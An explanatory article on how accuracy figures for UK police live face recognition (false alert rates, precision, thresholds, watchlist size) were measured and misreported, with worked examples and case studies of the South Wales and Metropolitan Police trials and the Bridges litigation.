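# Police face recognition accuracy figures: how metric, watchlist and threshold misled the debate, and what AI safety reports can learn

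## Why one face recognition trial yields several accuracy figures

Live face recognition is software that compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of wanted people and raises an alert when it finds a likely match. Police run it from vans or fixed cameras, usually in busy streets. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* lists thirteen forces in England and Wales that had used it by November 2025. Retrospective face recognition instead compares a stored image, such as a still from a shop's camera, with those in a large police database.

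Police, academics and campaigners have disagreed widely since the early trials about how often live face recognition goes wrong. In 2019, University of Essex researchers who had observed the Metropolitan Police's London trials reported that 81% of the system's matches were wrong. The police replied that it made a mistake in one case in 1,000. Verdict reported that much of the gap arose because the researchers divided the wrong matches by all matches, while the police divided them by all the faces scanned. Essex Police accepts in its public guide, *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), that no single figure can express the accuracy of such a system. The reasons are mostly arithmetical and apply to any trial.

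### From camera to stop

Before an operation, officers assemble a watchlist of reference images, mostly of people wanted for crimes but also of some who are missing or at risk. The software turns each image into a template, a digital description of the face's features. As people walk towards the camera, the software finds their faces in the video, makes a template of each and compares it with the watchlist templates. Each comparison produces a similarity score, which measures how alike the two images are.

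A score of 55 does not mean a 55% chance that the two images show the same person, and a score from one supplier's scale can't be interpreted on another's. Essex Police ran into this problem when it announced that it would set its system "at 0.6 or above" so that false alerts would fall equally on different groups. Big Brother Watch, a digital rights group, pointed out that the figure came from tests of a different company's software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

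The police choose a threshold score. The software raises an alert only when a face scores at or above that threshold against an image on the watchlist, and an officer then sees the two pictures side by side.

When the software raises an alert, an officer looks at it, allows for things like poor light or a lowered head, and decides whether to approach the person. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), part of the official guidance for forces in England and Wales, calls this step adjudication. Many alerts can end there. If the officer does approach, a conversation or an identity check usually establishes whether the match was correct. The guidance therefore distinguishes a "false alert", which an officer rejects on the pictures alone, from a "confirmed false alert", where officers spoke to the person and found that the software had matched the wrong one. It distinguishes true alerts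 from confirmed true alerts in the same way. Anyone who calculates the share of correct alerts has to decide whether to count a match as correct when an officer has only compared the pictures, and how to treat people who left before an officer could speak to them.

### The rates, and who has a stake in each

Each person who passes the camera is either on the watchlist or not, and either triggers an alert or doesn't. This gives four counts: true alerts, misses, false alerts, and the large remainder of people the system correctly ignores. Nearly all the published accuracy figures divide one of these counts by some total, and most of the dispute is about which total to use.

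The true positive identification rate (TPIR), which police guidance also calls the true recognition rate, is the share of passes by people on the watchlist that the system correctly matches. If ten wanted people walk past the camera and nine set off a correct alert, the TPIR is 90%. This number matters most obviously to crime victims. For someone who has been robbed, it is the chance that the system notices the wanted robber walking past. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, part of a series of tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) prefer to report the complement, the miss rate, because readers stop noticing differences between numbers near 100. A fall in TPIR from 98.5% to 97% looks small, but it means the miss rate has doubled from 1.5% to 3%.

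The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is how often the system produces a match when someone who is not on the watchlist passes the camera. Police guidance calls it the false alert rate and divides the number of false alerts by everyone who passes, including people on the watchlist. This makes no practical difference when those people are a tiny part of the crowd. The rate can be low only because the system applies a threshold. A search that always returns a fixed number of candidates, however poor the matches, has an FPIR of 100%.

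Precision is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts, and one minus precision is the false share of alerts. An officer who receives an alert needs this figure to judge how likely the alert is to be right, and so does anyone considering whether an alert alone could justify a stop. News reports often call the false share of alerts the "false positive rate", which properly means the FPIR. This mistake can make the risk to a passer-by look several thousand times as high as it is.

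A false alert can also harm the person on the watchlist whose picture was matched, because the police may then record them as having been on a street they never visited.

### One crowd, worked through

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera, 20 of them are on the watchlist, and the system has a TPIR of 89% and an FPIR of 1 in 5,700. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a British test of the software that Essex Police use, reports those rates for an 18,000-image watchlist and a threshold of 55.

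About 18 of the 20 wanted people (89%) set off an alert. So do about 18 of the other 99,980 people (one in 5,700). The officers therefore receive about 36 alerts, half of which are wrong.

The general formula also uses the base rate *b*, the share of people passing the camera who are on the watchlist. Here *b* is 20 in 100,000, or 0.0002.

precision = *b* · TPIR / (*b* · TPIR + (1 − *b*) · FPIR)

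The numerator is the share of the whole crowd who are on the list and set off an alert. The denominator is that share plus the share who are not on the list but also set one off. With the numbers above, the fraction is 0.000178 divided by 0.000353, or just over 50%.

After a single afternoon's trial, it could be true both that the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in 5,700, as a police press officer might announce, and that half its alerts were wrong, as a campaigner might answer.

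A third figure, the least informative, is the share of the whole crowd that the system classified correctly, including everyone it correctly did not flag. The system made about 20 errors (18 false alerts and two misses), so by this measure it was 99.98% accurate. If the police had left it switched off, it would have missed all 20 wanted people but raised no false alerts, and it would also have been 99.98% accurate.

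If the same crowd contained 200 wanted people and the software were unchanged, true alerts would rise to 178, false alerts would stay at about 18, and precision would rise to 91%. At these two rates, true and false alerts are equal in number when about one in every 5,000 passers-by is wanted, and below that density most alerts are false.

Doctors have long known about this effect, which is why they do not screen whole populations for rare diseases. Even a very accurate test would then produce more false positives than true ones, as Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* explains. In *Facial recognition*, the statistician Thomas Lumley (2019) observes that medicine does accept screening tests with worse error rates than police face recognition, but that people consent to those tests and to whatever follows from them. People in the street have agreed to neither, so an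 error rate that is acceptable in one setting isn't necessarily acceptable in the other.

When the base rate is this low, a system can meet the usual police benchmark even though most of its alerts are wrong. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) suggests that the FPIR should be 1 in 1,000 or less in most operations. A system exactly at that limit would produce 100 false alerts in the crowd of 100,000, against 18 true ones if its TPIR were 89%, so 85% of its alerts would be wrong.

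### What moving the threshold does

The rates in the example apply to one threshold setting of the software. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts because fewer strangers score high enough to trigger one, but it also misses some wanted people whose scores are lowered by a bad angle or poor light. Lowering it has the opposite effects. The table applies the laboratory's rates at four thresholds to the crowd with 20 wanted people.

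| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 | 19 | 120 | 13% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | 18 | 53 | 26% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | 17 | 5 | 78% |

Over this range, raising the threshold looks worthwhile. Going from 45 to 60 misses one or two more wanted people but spares about 115 others a false alert. Because both rates change with the threshold, a TPIR and an FPIR make sense only as a pair taken at the same threshold. Quoting 94% from the top row with 1 in 20,000 from the bottom row would describe performance that the system does not achieve at any single threshold.

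The trade-off between false alerts and misses gets worse as the threshold rises. Twins and close lookalikes of people on the list can score above even a strict threshold. Grother and colleagues found that, once the threshold has removed the easy false positives, the remaining high scores between strangers overlap with the low scores that wanted people get from old or poor photographs. Beyond that point, each further cut in false alerts causes many more misses.

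The police have to choose a threshold by weighing missed offenders against false alarms. Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, advised Essex Police against going above 55, because dangerous offenders might then get past. Taylor also considered lowering the threshold to 51, which would raise identifications by 1.7% and false alarms by 0.23%, but thought the gain was not necessarily worth it.

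Even this careful advice depends on the size of the watchlist. The 0.23% applies only to the very large watchlist of 180,000 images that the laboratory used in its test. With 18,000 images, the entire FPIR at a threshold of 50 is only about 0.05%. On that shorter list, moving to 51 would add something like 23 false alerts in the crowd of 100,000, rather than 230. It would also catch, on average, a third of one extra wanted person, so Taylor's conclusion probably still holds.

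### What the length of the watchlist does

The software compares each passer-by with every image on the list, so a longer list gives more chances for a stranger to resemble somebody. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* sets out the standard model. Let FMR, the false match rate, be the chance that one comparison between two different people scores at or above the threshold *T*. A passer-by escapes a false alert only if all *N* comparisons stay below it, so

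FPIR(*N*, *T*) = 1 − (1 − FMR(*T*))^*N* ≈ *N* · FMR(*T*)

The approximation holds while the result is small, so a list *c* times as long has about *c* times the rate: FPIR(*cN*, *T*) ≈ *c* · FPIR(*N*, *T*). The National Physical Laboratory used this rule to scale the rate from its test list of 180,000 images to 1 in 5,700 for 18,000 images and 1 in 57,000 for 1,800. Dividing the FPIR by the list length gives the approximate error rate of a single comparison. An FPIR of 1 in 5,700 with 18,000 images means that a single comparison between strangers produces a false match only about once in 100 million times, so the false alerts result from the large number of comparisons.

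The TPIR barely changes with the size of the watchlist, because the similarity score between a wanted person's face and their own photograph does not depend on the other photographs on the list.

A shorter watchlist therefore makes a false alert less likely for a passer-by, but it may not make the alerts an officer receives any more reliable. If nine in ten images are deleted at random from the list of 18,000, the FPIR falls to 1 in 57,000, and the crowd of 100,000 yields about two false alerts instead of 18. But only about two of the 20 wanted people in the crowd are still on the list, so true alerts also fall to about two. Precision stays at 50% because it depends on the ratio between *b* and FPIR, and both have shrunk tenfold.

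Precision improves if the police shorten the watchlist by removing people who are unlikely to turn up. Suppose they cut it to 1,800 names and keep all 20 people who will walk past. The system would then produce 18 true alerts and about two false ones, a precision of about 90%. The length of a watchlist alone is therefore a poor guide to how reliable its alerts are.

The scaling rule fails when the FPIR is already large. If one stranger in five sets off an alert, the exact formula gives an FPIR of 89% for a list ten times as long, while the rule gives an impossible 200%. The rule also assumes that the added or removed images are a fair sample of the rest. People of the same sex, age group and origin tend to resemble each other more than people picked at random, so a list made up mostly of young men will cause more false alerts among young men in the crowd than among elderly women. Deleting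 the young men's pictures would cut the rate for young male passers-by much faster than the rule predicts, and do little for anyone else.

The most awkward exception is the significant minority of algorithms that, NIST notes, do not treat a search as a series of separate comparisons. Some adjust their scores so that the FPIR stays the same however long the list is. With such an algorithm, random thinning would cut the number of wanted people on the list tenfold but leave the number of false alerts unchanged, so precision in the example would drop from 50% to about 9%.

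This exception is relevant to the College of Policing's advice that the number of false alerts depends greatly on how many people pass the camera and "to a lesser extent" on the size of the watchlist. For software that follows the standard model, the two matter equally. The expected number of false alerts is close to the number of passers-by times *N* times FMR, so doubling either one roughly doubles the alerts.

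### The misses that nobody sees

The TPIR is usually unknown in street deployments, although the discussion so far has treated it as known. Calculating it requires knowing how many people on the watchlist walked past the cameras, and the police usually don't know that. An officer sees a false alert and can check it, but when the software misses a wanted person, there is no alert and no log entry. Forces also destroy the watchlist after each operation, which makes a later recount even harder.

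Reports from real operations therefore tend to give the figures that police can count. In the spring of 2026 Essex Police resumed live face recognition after a pause. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* covers a company announcement that 353,000 faces were scanned, with 57 arrests and no false matches. These results are evidence about the FPIR. At the laboratory's rates, that many faces would produce about 62 false alerts with a watchlist of 18,000 images, or six with a list of 1,800, so a total of zero suggests a short watchlist or software that did better than in the test. The results are not evidence about the TPIR, because the 57 people arrested might have been nearly all of the wanted people who passed or a small fraction of them.

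According to the College of Policing, a force can measure the rate only by planting people in the crowd and counting how often they pass the cameras. The force puts its own officers or staff on a special list, sends them through the crowd and compares the number of passes with the number of alerts. The National Physical Laboratory's 89% comes from film of an exercise of this kind, in which 401 recruited people each walked past police cameras about ten times, wearing a barcode badge that someone scanned on every walk.

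University of Cambridge researchers ran another such test for Essex Police in 2025. They had 188 actors walk past the force's vans in Chelmsford, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. False identifications were again extremely rare. But the system, which used software from the same supplier and a threshold of 55, identified only 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, Biometric Update reported.

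Test conditions may explain some of the gap between 89% and 51%. The laboratory's volunteers had their reference photographs taken on the day they were filmed walking, all the filming days were bright, and the organisers had asked them not to look down at their phones. Real wanted people have custody pictures that may be years old, and some don't want to be seen, so the true recognition rate for them could well be lower than in either test.

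The difference would not have been visible in the alert log of an ordinary operation, which doesn't record the wanted people the system missed. Ten true alerts in an afternoon could mean that 11 wanted people came past and the system detected nearly all of them, or that 20 came past and it missed half.

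## South Wales, 2017 to 2020: the "92% wrong" football final

Cardiff hosted the final of the Champions League, European football's main club competition, on 3 June 2017. South Wales Police had won a Home Office grant that January to try live face recognition, and the final was its first large deployment. For four days the force ran NeoFace Watch, a system from the Japanese company NEC, in marked vans and on fixed cameras at places such as the airport and the central station. The grant required an evaluation by Cardiff University, and six of the university's researchers watched the operators at work that week.

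*An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition* (Davies, Innes and Dawson, 2018) describes a difficult start. The system stuttered and froze when crowds filled the picture, and one alert reached the operators 90 seconds after the software made the match. The officers meant to stop people had often gone to deal with something else. The live system led to one arrest in four days.

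The numbers became public in May 2018, after a Wired journalist made a freedom-of-information request. The force reported 2,470 alerts, 173 of them true and 2,297 false. The BBC's *2,000 wrongly matched with possible criminals at Champions League* reported that 92% of the alerts were false, and other outlets repeated the figure.

### What the 92% measured

Of the 2,470 alerts, 2,297 were false. That is 92.996%, so the 92% figure should have been 93%. Someone presumably dropped the decimals instead of rounding. Precision was therefore 7%, or about one true alert in 14.

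Meyer (2018), in *Police Tested Facial Recognition at a Major Sporting Event*, correctly described the 92% figure as the share of potential matches that were false. Ars Technica's *UK police say 92% false positive facial recognition is no big deal* (2018) and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 310* both call it a "false positive rate". That would make it the FPIR, and an FPIR of 92% would have meant about 156,000 false alerts in a crowd of 170,000.

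The claim that the system had wrongly identified more than 2,000 people as possible criminals was closer to the truth. But the force had counted alerts rather than people, and anyone who walked past two vans could set off two. Some alerts also didn't flag anyone as a possible criminal. Davies and colleagues' own count included 367 alerts that matched a face in the crowd with a police officer, because the force had put some of its staff on a test list.

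### How many faces the cameras scanned

Nobody can calculate the exact FPIR for the final, because the force did not count the faces its cameras scanned. It only started using a counter, NEC's Flow, that autumn.

Reporters wrote that 170,000 people had been in Cardiff, but that figure was a forecast. According to Davies and colleagues, more than 310,000 people were in the city on the day of the match. Neither number counts faces scanned, so dividing by either would be wrong. Many visitors never went near a camera, others passed several, and the cameras had already been running for days before the match.

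A later court case gives a better lower limit on the FPIR. In *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD*, the first judgment on the South Wales trial, Haddon-Cave and Swift (2019) record an estimate that the force may have scanned around 500,000 faces in about 50 deployments during 2017 and 2018. Even if all those scans had taken place at the final, which is impossible, the FPIR would have been 0.46%.

| False alerts (2,297) divided by | Result | Weakness |
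|---|---|---|
| All alerts: 2,470 | 93% | Ignores everyone the system did not flag |
| Expected visitors: 170,000 | 1.4%, or 1 in 74 | A forecast of visitors, not a count of faces |
| People in the city that day: 310,000 | 0.74%, or 1 in 135 | Covers one day of four; many passed no camera |
| Faces scanned in about 50 deployments: 500,000 | 0.46%, or 1 in 218 | Far too many faces for one event, so the true rate was higher |

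Even the lowest of these rates is more than four times the limit of 1 in 1,000 that police guidance now suggests. The cameras would have had to scan 2.3 million faces to stay within that limit. The FPIR at the final was therefore poor, even though nobody can say exactly what it was.

In *Policing Uses of Live Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom*, Fussey and Murray distrust rates per face scanned, because the huge number of people the system doesn't flag can make the experience of those it does flag look trivial. For the football final, for example, the force could have used all 170,000 visitors as the denominator and announced that its system had raised no false alarm about 98.6% of them.

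### Which pictures the software searched

The BBC was also describing a different tool when it wrote that the software compared faces with about 500,000 custody images. *Facial recognition proves 'more than a match'* (Hudson, 2018), a report for the trade magazine Police Professional, explained that the force used "AFR Identify" to search its custody photographs retrospectively and "AFR Locate" to compare faces from live cameras with a much shorter watchlist.

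Davies and colleagues report that the live watchlist at the final held about 1,200 images. The force had sorted them by colour: red for a few people it considered a serious risk to the public, amber for those with convictions for more serious offences, green for people whose presence it only wanted to know about, and blue for police staff. Haddon-Cave and Swift put the live system's maximum capacity at 2,000 images, so it could not have held the custody database.

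The campaign group Big Brother Watch made a similar mistake, saying the live cameras searched 450,000 pictures. The larger number made the software look far better than it was, even though it sounded more alarming. With 1,200 images, an FPIR of 0.46% means one false match in about 260,000 comparisons, but with 500,000 images it would mean one in about 109 million, roughly the standard of the software Essex Police use today.

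### The force's defence

South Wales Police told the BBC that the false alerts were due to poor-quality pictures from UEFA (which runs the competition), Interpol and other bodies, and to this being the first major use of the equipment. Meyer reports that the force also blamed an old NEC algorithm, since replaced.

The pictures were part of the problem. Davies and colleagues found that 15 people on the watchlist accounted for more than a quarter of all alerts, and that 13 of the 15 had photographs taken outside a custody suite. Many were squinting, smiling or holding their heads at an angle. But even if the force had left all 15 off the list and lost no true alerts, about nine in ten of the remaining alerts would still have been false.

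The threshold probably mattered more. The force set it at 0.55, on a scale from 0 to 1, because NEC recommended that value. More than 1,600 of the 2,632 alerts in the university's count scored 0.57 or less, so a threshold of 0.58 would have removed about 60% of the alerts, perhaps including some true ones. The force raised the threshold for later events.

In a statement reproduced by Statewatch (2018), a civil liberties group, the force also said that it had never arrested anyone after a false alert and that no member of the public had complained. No source contradicts this, but officers did stop people by mistake. The researchers heard of a woman in her early twenties who was upset that the system had taken her for someone of about 50. One man came back to the van after officers had wrongly stopped him, worried that it would keep happening. Most such encounters were friendly, and officers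 often invited people into the van to see the picture the system had matched them to.

The most impressive number in the defence was 450 arrests in nine months, but hardly any can have come from the live cameras. Davies and colleagues attribute 18 arrests to live deployments between June 2017 and March 2018, which would be 4% of the total. The tool for searching custody photographs had produced 675 possible matches by May 2018, more than 350 of which had led to charging decisions. The arrests are therefore good evidence that this tool helped detectives, but very weak evidence about scanning crowds.

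Hudson also reports "more than 2,000 positive matches" for the whole programme, which is harder to explain. By March 2018 the university had counted 440 search results that operators accepted and fewer than 150 true live alerts. The closest number in its evaluation is 2,136, the total searches officers had requested.

### What the Cardiff researchers found

The evaluation covered ten months. The researchers spent more than 45 hours watching operators and compared the system's record of all alerts with the logbooks in which operators wrote whether they thought each alert was true.

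The logbooks had large gaps. For the final, the researchers found 78 alerts that operators had marked as true, while the force reported 173. Subtracting the other events from the evaluation's totals leaves 1,916 alerts marked as false and 638, nearly a quarter, with no clear decision. The false share could have been anywhere from 73% to 97%, depending on how many of those 638 were false. The force's figures have no category for unknown results, and Davies and colleagues mention those figures without reconciling the two counts.

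Later events produced far fewer alerts, and usually a larger share of them were true. The table leaves out alerts for police staff on the test list, except at the final.

| Event | Algorithm | Threshold | Alerts | Marked true | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champions League final, four days | Old | 0.55 | 2,632 | 78 | 3% |
| Elvis festival, two days | Old | 0.60 | 18 | 11 | 61% |
| Anthony Joshua boxing match | Mostly old | 0.57 | 60 | 5 | 8% |
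| Autumn rugby, four matches | New | 0.57 | 91 | 13 | 14% |
| Kasabian concert | New | Not stated | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| Six Nations rugby, three matches | New | 0.59 | 48 | 22 | 46% |

Davies and colleagues attribute the rise from 3% to 46% to the new algorithm and to operators' growing familiarity with the settings. There is direct evidence that the new algorithm was better, because at the boxing match it raised alerts that the old one missed on the same camera feeds. But it can't be the whole explanation. The highest share in the table came from the old algorithm, at a small festival where the force had raised the threshold to 0.60 and used only good custody photographs. A month later the force lowered the threshold to 0.57, and the share fell to 8%. The new algorithm also did much better at 0.59 than at 0.57. The events were too different and the numbers too small to separate these causes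 properly.

The FPIR seems to have improved too. Haddon-Cave and Swift report that the force scanned about 21,500 faces at one rugby international in November 2017, and Hudson reports 71 false alerts across all four autumn matches. Even if all 71 had come from that one match, the rate would have been about 1 in 300, lower than the lowest estimate for the final.

All the shares in the table depend on operators' judgement from two pictures. Fussey and Murray point out that a person may reject a correct alert. Operators also accepted wrong ones. Of the 22 Six Nations alerts they marked as true, five led to an arrest, and in seven cases officers stopped someone and found that the match was wrong. Most of the others had no clear outcome. Without the seven wrong matches, the share of true alerts falls from 46% to at most 31%.

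None of this measures the TPIR. Alerts for the police staff on the test list were supposed to measure it, but operators did not log them consistently, so the researchers ran their own small trial at the Wales–Italy match in March 2018. Seven volunteers put their photographs on the watchlist and walked past the cameras more than 90 times, at different speeds and angles and wearing various hats, scarves and glasses. The software matched them on 76% of the walks.

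The evaluation also gives a figure of 81%, which excludes slow walks straight towards the camera because they produced unexpectedly many misses. They should have been included, since that is the most ordinary way to walk past a camera, so 76% is the fairer figure. Even 76% may be too high for the force's normal settings, because one van was apparently still using the old threshold of 0.55 on the day of the trial. The trial also tested only seven faces. The software missed one volunteer, who had blinked and tried not to laugh in the photograph, half the time. The researchers warned against drawing robust conclusions about accuracy.

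ID Tech Wire nevertheless reported that the live system could identify a person 76% of the time. Biometric Update's *South Wales Police facial recognition system accuracy improving but in-the-wild results lag* compared the 76% with match rates of 26% and 22%, as if the system still had to close the gap. With the new algorithm, 26% was the share of live alerts that operators marked as true, and 22% was the share of requests to the search tool that produced a match they accepted. Most of the failed requests involved pictures too poor to search. Recognising more of the people on the watchlist would not by itself have raised either percentage to 76%.

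### What the courts made of the evidence

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, challenged the force in court with the support of Liberty, a human rights organisation. The case centred on two deployments where Bridges had been near the cameras, in a shopping street in December 2017 and outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. The software raised 11 alerts on those two days and nine were true, a precision of 82%, compared with 7% at the football final.

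Haddon-Cave and Swift dismissed the claim in September 2019. They found the two deployments proportionate, noting among other things that the police had not wrongly arrested anyone, and they regarded the operator's check of each alert as an important safeguard. Their account of the technology mixes up two of the rates. It defines the "false alarm rate" as "the percentage of incorrect matches identified by the software", which sounds like the false share of alerts. It then says people commonly suggest a threshold that keeps this rate to 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001%. Percentages that small make sense for an FPIR or for single comparisons, but a reader who relied on the definition would expect at most one alert in 1,000 to be wrong.

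Bridges also argued that the force had never properly considered whether the software made more false matches for women and ethnic minorities. Under the Equality Act 2010, public bodies must have due regard to such effects. The High Court judges thought this complaint had "an air of unreality" because there was no firm evidence that the software was biased.

In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal rejected this reasoning as backwards, since the duty exists to make an authority find out. The judges then examined the force's own evidence. Constable Dominic Edgell had reviewed the 290 alerts between the football final and June 2018 and had seen no sign of bias by sex or ethnicity.

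| | Alerts | True | False | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 82% |

The judges held that these figures could not settle the question, because nobody knew how many men and women had walked past without setting off an alert. The women's FPIR was about two-thirds of the men's if women made up half the crowd, but twice the men's if they made up a quarter, as they might at a rugby match. The two rates were equal only if women made up about 40% of the crowd.

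The fact that a larger share of women's alerts were false does not prove bias either. Software that was equally accurate for women and men would produce the same pattern if a smaller proportion of the women passing the cameras were on the watchlist. Many of the women's false alerts also came from two watchlist images of people whose features were so generic that they matched many different faces.

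There was even less evidence on ethnicity. Edgell classed 98% of the true alerts and 98.5% of the false ones as "white north European", which leaves about five alerts for everyone else. Davies and colleagues, who covered a slightly shorter period, had counted 17 people from black or minority ethnic backgrounds. Both numbers are too small to compare error rates between ethnic groups.

The force could not get the missing denominator because it deleted the data of people who did not match, to protect their privacy. The judges accepted this but said that the software might still be biased and needed testing. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, could not say whether NeoFace Watch was biased without seeing NEC's training data. An NEC executive said that the data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but would not release the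 details for commercial reasons.

The Court of Appeal found that the force had failed in its equality duty because it had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent checks, that the software was not biased. The court did not find that the software was biased. A human check on each alert did not make up for the failure, because people also misidentify faces. The judges also declared the force's use of the cameras unlawful on privacy and data protection grounds.

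### The totals

South Wales Police announced in April 2023 that it would bring back the cameras, after an independent test of the algorithm it shared with London. The force said the test had found no issues with bias or discrimination in how it used the cameras (ITV News, *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras*, 2023).

Adding the force's figures for the football final to Edgell's 290 later alerts gives 2,760 alerts for the first year of the trial, of which 255 were true and 2,505 false. More than nine in ten of the false alerts came from the four days around the final. False alerts made up 91% of the total, but 72% without the final, in line with the 28% accuracy that the BBC reported for the later deployments. With an estimated 500,000 faces scanned, there was about one false alert for every 200 scans. This understates the rate, because the count of faces runs to the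 end of 2018 and the count of alerts stops in June.

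## The London trials, 2016 to 2019: 98%, 81%, 64% and 0.1% from one programme

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) ran ten test deployments of live face recognition between August 2016 and February 2019. The software came from NEC, which also supplied South Wales Police. The watchlists held people the force was actually looking for, so an alert could lead to an arrest. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) lists all ten deployments. Fussey and Murray, both University of Essex academics, joined the programme partway through. Fussey watched the last six deployments in full, mostly from the control rooms where officers received the alerts.

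| Deployment | Date | Watchlist | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notting Hill Carnival | 28–29 August 2016 | 266 | 1 |
| Notting Hill Carnival | 27–28 August 2017 | 528 | 96 |
| Remembrance Sunday, Whitehall | 12 November 2017 | 42 | 7 |
| Port of Hull, helping Humberside Police | 13–14 June 2018 | 144 | 0 |
| Stratford | 28 June 2018 | 489 | 5 |
| Stratford | 26 July 2018 | 306 | 1 |
| Soho | 17 December 2018 | 2,226 | 5 |
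| Soho | 18 December 2018 | 2,226 | 9 |
| Romford | 31 January 2019 | 2,401 | 10 |
| Romford | 14 February 2019 | 1,996 | 16 |

The programme produced 150 alerts, 96 of them in one carnival weekend.

Parikiaki's *London Policing Ethics Panel final report on the Met's trial* (2019) reprints a statement from the Met that its final watchlists contained only people wanted for violence-related offences. Fussey and Murray found the criteria less clear, because "wanted" could mean anything from wanted by a court to wanted for questioning. Officers also had to compile each list by hand from several databases, and some entries were out of date by the time the cameras were running.

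### The 98% headline

Big Brother Watch published the 98% figure in May 2018, when the Met had completed only the first three deployments. By then the system had raised 104 alerts, of which 102, or 98%, were false. The 92% figure from the Cardiff football final is also the share of alerts that were false.

Fudzilla's *London coppers prepare to bring in inaccurate facial recognition system* correctly describes the 98% figure as the share of alerts that were false. The Verge Today's *London police chief 'completely comfortable' using facial recognition* calls it a "98 percent error rate", which a reader could easily take to mean that the system was wrong about nearly everyone it scanned. Fussey and Murray give it as a national figure for police forces, which can't be right. South Wales Police had far more alerts and a smaller share of them were false, so combining the two forces' alerts gives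 about 91%.

Of the 102 false alerts, 95 came from the 2017 carnival. The headline figure therefore mostly reflects one crowded street festival and an older algorithm, which the Met had replaced by the summer of 2018. The other two deployments produced eight alerts, seven of them false, which is too few to say much about accuracy.

### What happened to the 46 later alerts

The six deployments that Fussey observed produced 46 alerts, and the researchers analysed 42. They left out three that went off before officers were in place to respond, and a second match of somebody the police had already stopped that afternoon.

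| Deployment | Alerts analysed | Rejected on the pictures | Person lost | Checked and wrong | Checked and right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, June | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, July | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Romford, January | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Romford, February | 15 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 42 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

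At Stratford, officers accepted all five alerts they could act on, and all five were wrong. They first overruled the software on the first day in Soho, when it matched a passer-by with a much older woman. Rejections then became common, and on the second day in Soho officers rejected six of the nine alerts, including two that matched a passer-by with someone of the opposite sex.

In all, officers rejected 16 alerts and tried to stop 26 people. They lost four, usually in a crowd. They checked the identity of the other 22 using documents or a mobile fingerprint scanner, and found that 14 were not the person on the watchlist.

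Looking at the pictures first therefore raised the share of correct matches only from 8 in 42 to 8 in 22. Fussey and Murray call the officers' judgement of matches "extremely unreliable", but the working conditions were also poor. At one briefing an officer told colleagues that the technology was "100% effective" at spotting people on the list. Radios failed inside the van. At Stratford the street team stood so close to the cameras that matched people walked past within seconds, before anyone could compare the pictures properly.

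At the last deployment, the van team's policy was to attempt a stop whenever its members disagreed about a match. Officers on the street also received the alerts directly on handheld devices, and some acted before the control room had decided. In one such case, five plainclothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old boy in school uniform and led him by the wrists into a side street. The control room later rejected the match, and the identity check showed that it was wrong.

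Even a correct match could be of little use. One of the eight people correctly matched was no longer wanted. Another was on the list for an offence that the courts had apparently already dealt with, and officers arrested that person for a lesser one. The other six alerts found the right person for a reason that still applied. One of the 14 people wrongly matched was wanted for something else, and officers arrested that person too.

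### How 8 out of 42 became "81% inaccurate"

Fussey and Murray report that officers confirmed eight of the 42 matches as correct, or 19%. Journalists reported the remaining 81%. *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) called the system "81 per cent inaccurate" and said it regularly led to wrongful stops. *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police* (Davies, 2019), published by ABC News, reported that 81% of the suspects the system flagged were innocent.

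Officers rejected 16 of the other 34 alerts and lost the person in four more, so nobody established who those 20 people were. Fussey and Murray tried to prevent this misreading. They explain in a footnote that the matches "were only verifiably correct on eight occasions", which does not mean that the other 34 were wrong. In their totals they write "verified correct" and "verified incorrect" instead of true and false positives.

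The false share of alerts depends on what one assumes about those 20 people.

| False share | Calculation | Treatment of the 20 unchecked alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 34 of 42 | All wrong |
| 71% | 30 of 42 | The 16 rejected alerts wrong, the four lost people correctly matched |
| 64% | 14 of 22 | Left out |
| 33% | 14 of 42 | All right |

Precision could therefore have been anywhere from 19% to 67%. The top of that range is not believable, because it counts alerts where the person was the wrong sex as correct matches. If officers were right to reject all 16, precision was between 19% and 29%, but they may have been wrong about some. At the last Romford deployment, the control room rejected an alert, street officers stopped the person anyway, and the match was correct.

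The 64% covers only people whom officers stopped because of an alert. It is the chance that officers had the wrong person, which is what the person they stopped would care about. It is less informative about the software, because officers had already rejected many of its worst matches.

London's 81% and the South Wales percentages use different definitions of a false alert. In South Wales, the Cardiff researchers counted an alert as false if the operator judged it to be false. Fussey and Murray also show that this method would give 38% (16 of 42) for London. That figure counts as true the 14 matches that identity checks had shown to be wrong.

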